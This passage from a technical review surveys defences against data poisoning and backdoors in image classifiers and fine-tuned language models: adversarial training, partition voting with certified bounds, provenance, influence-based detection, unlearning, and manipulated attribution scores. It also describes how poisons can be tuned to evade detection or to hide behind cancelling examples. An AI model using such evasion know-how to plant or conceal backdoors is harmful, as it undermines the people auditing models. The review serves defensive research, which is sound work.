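3. Alter the simulated poisons with five updates of gradient matching against the current model.
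4. Train on all the images with their correct labels.

The model thus learns to classify the targets correctly despite poisons designed to prevent it. The defender has an advantage over the attacker here because the defender can use the actual model instead of a surrogate.

Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials without the defence and in none of 20 with it, though the true success rate against the defence could still be as high as about 14%. The defence reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3% and increased training time from 16 minutes to over four hours.

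The success rate of MetaPoison, which differentiates through training steps, fell from 69.5% to 10% whether the defender simulated MetaPoison itself or gradient matching. Accuracy fell from 86.1% to 81.3% when the simulated attack was MetaPoison, and to 78.4% when it was gradient matching.

Where possible, the attackers trained their surrogates with the same defence. Geiping and colleagues also tried applying the defence to the poisons while crafting them, but this weakened the poisons because the extra alterations hid the gradient the attack needed. This failure might mean that strong poisons no longer exist under the defence, or only that the optimiser didn't find them. Averaging over many random draws of the defence, or differentiating through a whole defended training run, would be a harder test, but it would also take a lot of compute, since every training step already contains five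 attack updates.

### Secrecy and randomness

Keeping the seed, data order and random crops secret does not reliably stop an attacker from crafting useful poisons. Geiping and colleagues assumed an attacker without this knowledge when they introduced gradient matching, and the attack still succeeded 90% of the time. MetaPoison and the metagradient attack also average over random training runs.

If r stands for everything random in the victim's training, and φ is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, then

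max over z of E[φ(r, z)] ≤ E[max over z of φ(r, z)]

An attacker who must average over r can reach at most the left side, while one who knows r in advance can reach the right side. The difference is the most an attacker can lose by not knowing r. If the left side is already 90%, that loss is at most 10 percentage points.

Keeping the type of defence secret can matter more. In tests by Borgnia and colleagues, attacks on four-image mixup succeeded 55% of the time when the attacker knew about the defence and 5% when the attacker didn't. Secrecy stops helping once the attacker guesses the defence or crafts poisons against several likely ones. Choosing an erratic training routine isn't dependable either, since about three quarters of the metagradient attack's damage carried over from a smooth routine to a standard one.

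Randomness is more useful when it destroys part of the poison. An attacker who knows that the victim uses CutMix still can't predict where the patches will fall. The adaptive attack did no better than the ordinary one, and with about 20 runs of each, the apparent drop from 75% to 60% could easily be due to chance.

The defender can also train several models on the same data with different seeds and take a majority vote of their predictions. With 11 independently seeded models, voting would cut the success rate of poisons that work on 30% of seeds to about 8%, but it would raise the success rate of poisons that work on 70% of seeds to about 92%.

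### Partitioning the data and voting

Voting gives a firm guarantee if each model trains on different data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns every training example to one of k groups by a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself, so adding a poison can't move other examples between groups. It then trains one model per group and returns the label with the most votes.

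Suppose 50 models classify an image, with 31 votes for "bird", 12 for "dog" and 7 for other labels. Adding or deleting one training example changes only one group, so at worst it turns one vote for "bird" into a vote for "dog" and narrows the 19-vote lead by two. After nine such changes "bird" still wins by 22 votes to 21, but after ten it loses by 21 to 22. The prediction is therefore safe against any nine additions or deletions. In general, the number of changes a prediction is guaranteed to withstand is half the lead, rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, one vote is subtracted from the lead before halving.

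Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it deletes the old version and adds a new one, possibly in different groups. The guarantee against nine changes therefore covers only four altered images.

The number of groups affects accuracy and protection. More groups allow larger leads but leave each model with less data. The table gives the number of additions or deletions for which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and guaranteed safe.

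| Dataset | Groups | Changes tolerated | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |

The guarantee holds for every attack, including one that differentiates exactly through all the models. It holds even if the attacker knows the seeds and the data order, which Levine and Feizi fix so that each model depends only on its own data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool the model without poisoning.

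The defence greatly reduces accuracy on photographs. With 50 groups, the models together classified 70% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while an undefended model still classified 78% correctly after the metagradient attack. That attack altered 1,000 images, which count as 2,000 changes here, far more than the guarantee covers. An attack of that size could still fail, because the calculation assumes that every poison flips a vote and that the attacker can choose new poisons for each test image. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy must use one set of poisons for all the test images.

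*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantees by using each example in several models. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence when their individual models learn as efficiently as possible from limited data.

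### Control over sources

Records of where each example came from, and of any later changes, reduce the set of poisons an attacker can submit, Z, without changing how the model responds to them. The attacker can't differentiate through these records as they could through a filter that inspects content. The metagradient attack on CIFAR-10, for instance, replaced images in an existing dataset, so a defender with a trusted fingerprint of each original file would notice every replacement. Fingerprints wouldn't help if the images were already poisoned when the defender first collected them.

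The trials discussed here provide much less evidence for this approach. Li and colleagues assume that a defender who gathers data from the web can't fully verify the origin and integrity of every example, so they filter by content. A stricter defender could discard everything unverified, but would lose useful data. For example, keeping only a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by about 7 points in the experiments on poisoning whole datasets.

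Records of origin could also strengthen partitioning. If the defender put all the data from one source into the same group, a malicious contributor could change only one vote, however many examples they supplied. The guarantee would then depend on the number of compromised sources instead of the number of poisoned examples. But the defender would have to stop attackers from posing as many separate sources, and models trained on single sources might be less accurate.

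## Using attribution to find poisoned examples

A defender who notices a suspicious mistake can use attribution to search for the training examples behind it. The attacker wants to know which edits to the data would raise φ, and the defender wants to know which examples did raise it. The search has five steps:

1. Pick a bad output, such as a photograph of a bird that the model labels "dog", and let f measure how strongly the model favours it.
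2. Compute the derivative of f with respect to the weight of every training example.
3. Flag the examples with the highest scores, because deleting them should lower f the most.
4. Delete them and retrain, or try to remove their effect from the existing model.
5. Check that the bad output has gone and that the model still works on ordinary inputs.

A single metagradient scores every example at once, so the cost depends on the number of bad outputs, not on the number of suspects.

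### A worked case

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried such a search in *Delta-Influence*, using ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with 500 gradient-matching poisons among the 50,000 training images. The defender knew of one misclassified test image but nothing about the attack.

Ordinary influence scores were no better than random selection at finding the poisons. TRAK flagged about half the dataset and caught about half the poisons. EK-FAC flagged roughly 11,000 images and caught 87 poisons, while a random selection of that size would have caught about 110.

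Delta-Influence, the paper's own method, measures how the EK-FAC scores change when the defender gives the misclassified test image a random new label and blurs, rotates or recolours it. A poison's score should fall sharply, because the poison supported one pairing of image and wrong label. Clean examples' scores usually change less and in no consistent direction. The defender repeats this with several alterations and flags the examples whose scores fall almost every time.

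This flagged about 2,900 images, including 97 of the 500 poisons. After retraining without them, the attack succeeded 0% of the time and test accuracy was 91.0%. When Wenjie Li and colleagues instead removed only the other 403 poisons, the attack still succeeded every time. A fifth of the poisons therefore seem to have caused nearly all of the attack's effect, which fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that about 8% of such poisons can be enough for an attack to succeed.

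The comparison is flawed because the first retraining also left out about 2,800 clean images, while the second left out none. Some of those images may have helped the attack, and removing only the 97 poisons would have tested this.

The results for other attacks on CIFAR-10 were better. Each cell gives the share of poisons found, then the share of flagged images that were poisons. The frequency trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole image, and the patch is a small mark in one corner.

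| Method | Gradient matching | Frequency trigger | Patch trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 50%, 1.0% | 71%, 1.4% | 94%, 1.9% |
| EK-FAC | 17%, 0.8% | 100%, 2.9% | 67%, 2.8% |
| Delta-Influence | 19%, 3.3% | 100%, 13.3% | 99%, 17.6% |

Across these attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Delta-Influence brought attack success below 5% in all six cases, while the next-best methods did so in three. But most of the images it flagged were clean, and the researchers tuned the detection thresholds on validation data, a step that may be hard for a defender who has no known poisons. A filter that detects unusual frequency patterns without using attribution found 94% of the gradient-matching poisons but only 3% of those with the frequency trigger.

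Attribution finds poisons more accurately when the search starts from several bad outputs. With a patch backdoor on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using five misclassified images instead of one raised the share of flagged images that were poisons from 49% to 67%. This isn't possible when an attack targets a single image, because there is only one bad output to use. Starting from a known poison instead of a bad output is unreliable. When the search on CIFAR-10 started from one of the gradient-matching poisons, it found 8% of the others, and the attack still worked.

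### Why influence scores miss poisons

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, had already found one reason that influence scores can miss poisoned examples. An example's score is proportional to its training gradient, which shrinks as the model learns to fit the example. Poisons are often easy to fit, so their scores can end up low. With the usual loss for two-class problems, the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives the correct label. An example that the model fits with 99.9% confidence therefore gets a score 300 times smaller than one it fits with 70% confidence, other things being equal.

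Researchers tested standard influence methods on a classifier for frogs and aeroplanes. Networks trained on 10,000 clean photographs classified handwritten zeros almost at random. After the researchers added 150 zeros labelled "aeroplane" to the training data, the networks classified every test zero as an aeroplane. The added zeros were clearly responsible, yet none of the methods consistently ranked them among the five most influential examples.

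Every poison can correctly receive a low score if the score measures the effect of deleting that poison alone. Suppose a model would always classify the target correctly without poisons, and each poison halves the chance that it does. Ten poisons reduce that chance to about 0.1%, and deleting one raises it only to about 0.2%. The ten scores add up to about one percentage point, although deleting all ten poisons would bring the chance back to 100%. Measuring the logarithm of the chance solves the problem in this example, because every poison contributes equally to it, but real poisons don't combine this simply.

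Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to divide each gradient by its length. Their main method, GAS, saves the model at several points t of training and computes, up to a constant,

GAS(i) = Σₜ ηₜ · cos(angle between ∇ℓᵢ and ∇ℓ_target at θₜ)

where ηₜ is the learning rate, ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i, and ℓ_target is the loss on the target with the label the model gave it. Gradient matching increases almost the same cosine, but for the poisons' combined gradient. Each poison may align only weakly with the target, so GAS can still miss some.

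GAS estimates the derivative less accurately in order to detect poisons better. It ignores the length of a gradient, which does affect training, and the way later steps change an example's effect. Still, in the demonstration, methods that used several models saved during training beat those that used only the final one by up to a factor of ten, because the earlier models had not yet fitted the poisons. But a method that credited each example only at the steps where training used it did worse than one that scored every example at every saved model. Crediting examples only at those steps can give two identical poisons very different scores because of their places in the data order.

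One of the four tested attacks poisons text by differentiating through simulated training. It added 50 poisons to 67,349 sentences from film reviews. GAS removed 99.6% of the poisons and about 13 of the clean sentences (0.02%). Against convex polytope poisons in images, it removed 65% of the poisons and again 0.02% of the clean data. Because the procedure keeps removing examples until the attack fails on its target, the small loss of clean data is more informative than the fact that every attack failed afterwards.

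The same scores can help a defender who doesn't yet know of a bad output. The defender lists the test inputs that matter and looks for any with an unusual number of extremely influential training examples. For the convex polytope attack, the true target ranked first about three times out of four. This works only if the list includes the target, which for a backdoor means an input containing the trigger.

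Hammoudeh and Lowd also let an attacker add a penalty for high GAS scores. GAS's ability to pick out the poisons fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect. But the attacker was fairly weak. Memory limits allowed only 40 poisons and four saved surrogate models, and the attacker treated those models as fixed because the exact gradient seemed intractable. With REPLAY, a stronger version of this test should now be possible on small networks.

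### Correcting for curvature

Influence functions can also underestimate the effect of deleting an example because they treat the curvature H as fixed. In the one-parameter model, suppose the clean label is 1, the poison label is 3 and training converges to θ = 2. Deleting the poison would move θ to 1, a change of −1. The poison's gradient is 2 − 3 = −1 and H is 2, so the ordinary formula predicts a change of only −0.5. Deleting the poison also halves H to 1, and using that value in the formula gives the correct change of −1.

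*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) uses this to correct influence scores with little extra computation. For logistic regression and similar models, it divides each ordinary score by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, roughly the share of the curvature that the example supplies in its own direction. An example among thousands of similar ones has a tiny h, but h can be close to 1 when a model has about as many parameters as examples, or more. A memorised poison often has high leverage, and its gradient is small because the model has fitted it.

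To test this, they added a test image with the wrong label to a training set of truck and car images, then trained a logistic regression on features from a fixed network. The rescaled score closely predicted how removing the poison would change the model's output for that image, while the ordinary score usually underestimated the change. A defender who uses the ordinary score and ignores effects below some threshold could therefore miss such a poison. The experiment did not measure how many clean images that threshold would flag.

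The correction is unlikely to help against groups of similar poisons. If a poison appears ten times, each copy has a leverage of at most 0.1, so rescaling raises its score by at most 11%. The summed scores still leave out interactions between examples, and Rubinstein and Hopkins's bound on the resulting error grows with the square of the number of examples removed.

### Searching fine-tuning data

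Results on language models are just as mixed. *Where Did It Go Wrong* (2025) reports an attempt to trace a backdoor to the poisoned 5% of the fine-tuning examples. Methods that compared parameter gradients did poorly, which the paper attributes to the similarity between clean and poisoned examples. A method that used gradients of the model's internal representations identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision.

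The choice of f, the output being measured, also matters: a defender who computes the derivative exactly can still fail to find the poisoned examples if f is the wrong output. In a backdoor test in *Which Influence Are We Estimating* (2026), comparing gradients worked better when f was the margin between possible answers than when it was the loss on the whole response.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, combine influence with knowledge of what an attacker might want. They fine-tuned nine models to summarise documents, using poisons that reversed the sentiment of a summary, made it toxic, changed a fact or introduced a bias. Their filter selects the 20% of examples with the largest influence, then flags those that fail a check for any of these four faults.

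With 10% of the data poisoned, the top fifth contained 71–86% of the poisons, compared with 20% by chance. But more than half the examples in that fifth were clean, so the filter depended heavily on the checks to separate them from the poisons. None of the paper's five comparison methods uses the checks alone, so it is hard to tell how much ranking by influence contributed. The paper also reports that the full filter found 84–94% of the poisons, which is often more than the top fifth contained. This is impossible if both figures refer to all the poisons, so the 84–94% may refer only to those in the top fifth.

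The attack was also easier to detect than an optimised one. The poisons were ordinary altered summaries and made up 5–20% of the data in the main tests. When the attacker spread them evenly across high, medium and low levels of influence, the reported share of poisons found fell from 90% to 74%.

### Removing the effect of the poisons

Retraining a large model may take too much computation. Machine unlearning methods try to remove the effect of chosen examples from an existing model with less. Thota and Nilizadeh, for instance, take up to 50 small steps that increase the loss on the flagged examples. This removed the poisoned behaviour in 85% of cases, compared with 100% for retraining without those examples. Unlearning took 14 minutes instead of 18 on their smaller models, and about eight minutes instead of several hours on larger ones.

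Unlearning can fail even if the defender has found every poison. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods, giving each the full list of poisons and up to 10% of the computation used for training. None consistently matched retraining without the poisons. Continued training on the clean data worked fairly well against Gradient Cancelling. With 1,250 poisons, it raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. It usually failed against targeted attacks.

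They suggest two reasons, which they tested on linear models. Poisons move the parameters further than the same number of random clean examples do, so undoing the change takes more steps. The poisons also move the parameters in directions almost at right angles to the gradients of the clean data, so further training on clean data hardly reverses the change.

*Delta-Influence* reports a more encouraging result, in which continued training without the flagged images removed the attacks about as well as full retraining did. This may differ from what Pawelczyk and colleagues found because of the limits they placed on computation, but neither paper tests this. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, also found that the methods' success against known poisons varied greatly with the attack and its settings.

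Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that if the defender's list of poisons is incomplete, the remaining ones can plant the backdoor again during retraining. Instead of retraining, they weaken the parameters most closely tied to the known poisons. In the worked case, removing a fifth of the poisons stopped gradient matching, but the frequency trigger survived unless the defender removed nearly all of them. The share of poisons found is therefore a poor measure of success unless the defender also tests the new model.

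That test should cover more than the original mistake. *Hidden Poison* describes an attack in which the attacker adds poisons along with examples that cancel their effect. The model behaves normally until someone removes the cancelling examples. A defender who deletes examples with both large positive and large negative scores could trigger such an attack by accident.

### Manipulated scores

A defender who relies on attribution also has to trust whoever trained the model. *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows that a manipulator can alter influence scores as they wish by making small changes to the model, without changing the training data. The manipulator searches near the honestly trained model's parameters for a model that gives a chosen example a higher score than the examples it is compared with.

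The 2024 version, *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, tests linear classifiers on features from a fixed network. For 64% of randomly chosen CIFAR-10 examples, the manipulator could make the chosen example the most influential in the dataset while losing at most 3% accuracy. The figures were 88% and 74% on two other image datasets. Giving the chosen example more weight in training never achieved this. The paper also proves that some examples' scores cannot be manipulated, whatever the model.

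This manipulator controls training, so the result doesn't show that someone who only contributes data could do the same. The result matters when a company buys a model from a contractor and audits it with influence scores. The company can protect itself by retraining the model from the recorded data, code and seed, and computing the scores on the retrained model.

### The missing test

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of exact metagradients for finding poisons. They are a natural candidate because MAGIC uses them to predict the effects of random deletions almost perfectly, but random examples rarely form a coordinated group. An exact derivative would include the early steps, before the model had fitted the poisons, which should help. But it would also include the effect of each poison's accidental place in the data order, and it would still describe deleting one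 poison while the others remained.

A useful experiment would go as follows:

1. Poison CIFAR-10 with gradient matching, with a simple backdoor and with the metagradient attack. Train victims with both a standard and a metasmooth routine, and record every random choice.
2. For each successful attack, start from one bad output, or from the loss on a batch of test images if the attack lowers overall accuracy.
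3. Score all the training examples with exact metagradients, truncated unrolling, GAS, EK-FAC and Delta-Influence.
4. Remove the same number of top-ranked examples for each method, either all at once or in small groups with new scores after each retraining.
5. Retrain with the original seed and with new ones, then measure attack success and clean accuracy.
6. As controls, remove random examples, only the poisons that each method found, and only the clean examples that it flagged by mistake.

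Comparing exact metagradients with truncated unrolling would show whether differentiating through the whole training run improves detection. Removing examples in groups and rescoring the rest would show whether repeated scoring can find poisons that mask one another's effects. The experiment should then let the attacker craft new poisons to evade the best detection method.

### Attacker and defender

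The defender has an easier derivative to compute than the attacker. If they kept records of the seed, data order and code, they can differentiate the actual training run, while the attacker has to find poisons that work on average over runs that haven't happened yet. The defender can also choose a metasmooth training routine in advance.

The defender also needs fewer metagradients than the attacker. They can start with one, which takes three to five times the computation of training, whereas the metagradient attack on CIFAR-10 used more than 800. For a model that costs many millions of dollars to train, even one metagradient through the whole run may be too expensive, and the defender might have to limit the search to fine-tuning.

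Even with accurate attribution scores, the attacker keeps some advantages. The attacker chooses the target, and the defender may never see the bad output. Any one of a vast number of poison sets can succeed, and a rough gradient may be enough to find one. The defender has to find enough of the set the attacker used, among far more clean examples. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisons, a method that finds all of them but wrongly flags 5% of the clean images will discard about 2,500 clean images, or about five for every poison.

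### Attacking one's own pipeline

Defenders can offset some of these disadvantages by running optimised attacks on their own training pipelines. Testing with randomly chosen poisons estimates the average harm, but a capable attacker will look for the poisons that do the most harm. In the language-model experiments by Muhamed and colleagues, changing only the choice of poisons raised the success rate from 3% to 80%. A developer who tested a weak set would badly underestimate the risk.

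The developer can give this simulated attacker knowledge that a real one would lack, including the architecture, the clean data and the defences. A successful attack shows how much harm is possible under those assumptions, and repeating it with less knowledge shows how much of the harm depends on what the attacker knows. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the optimiser may have missed poisons that would work.

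A developer can also use these attacks to make poisoned examples whose locations are known. Some can be used to set a detection method's thresholds, and others, made with different attacks, to test it. Some should be optimised for low attribution scores as well as for damage, since an attacker who knows about the attribution search will try to do the same.
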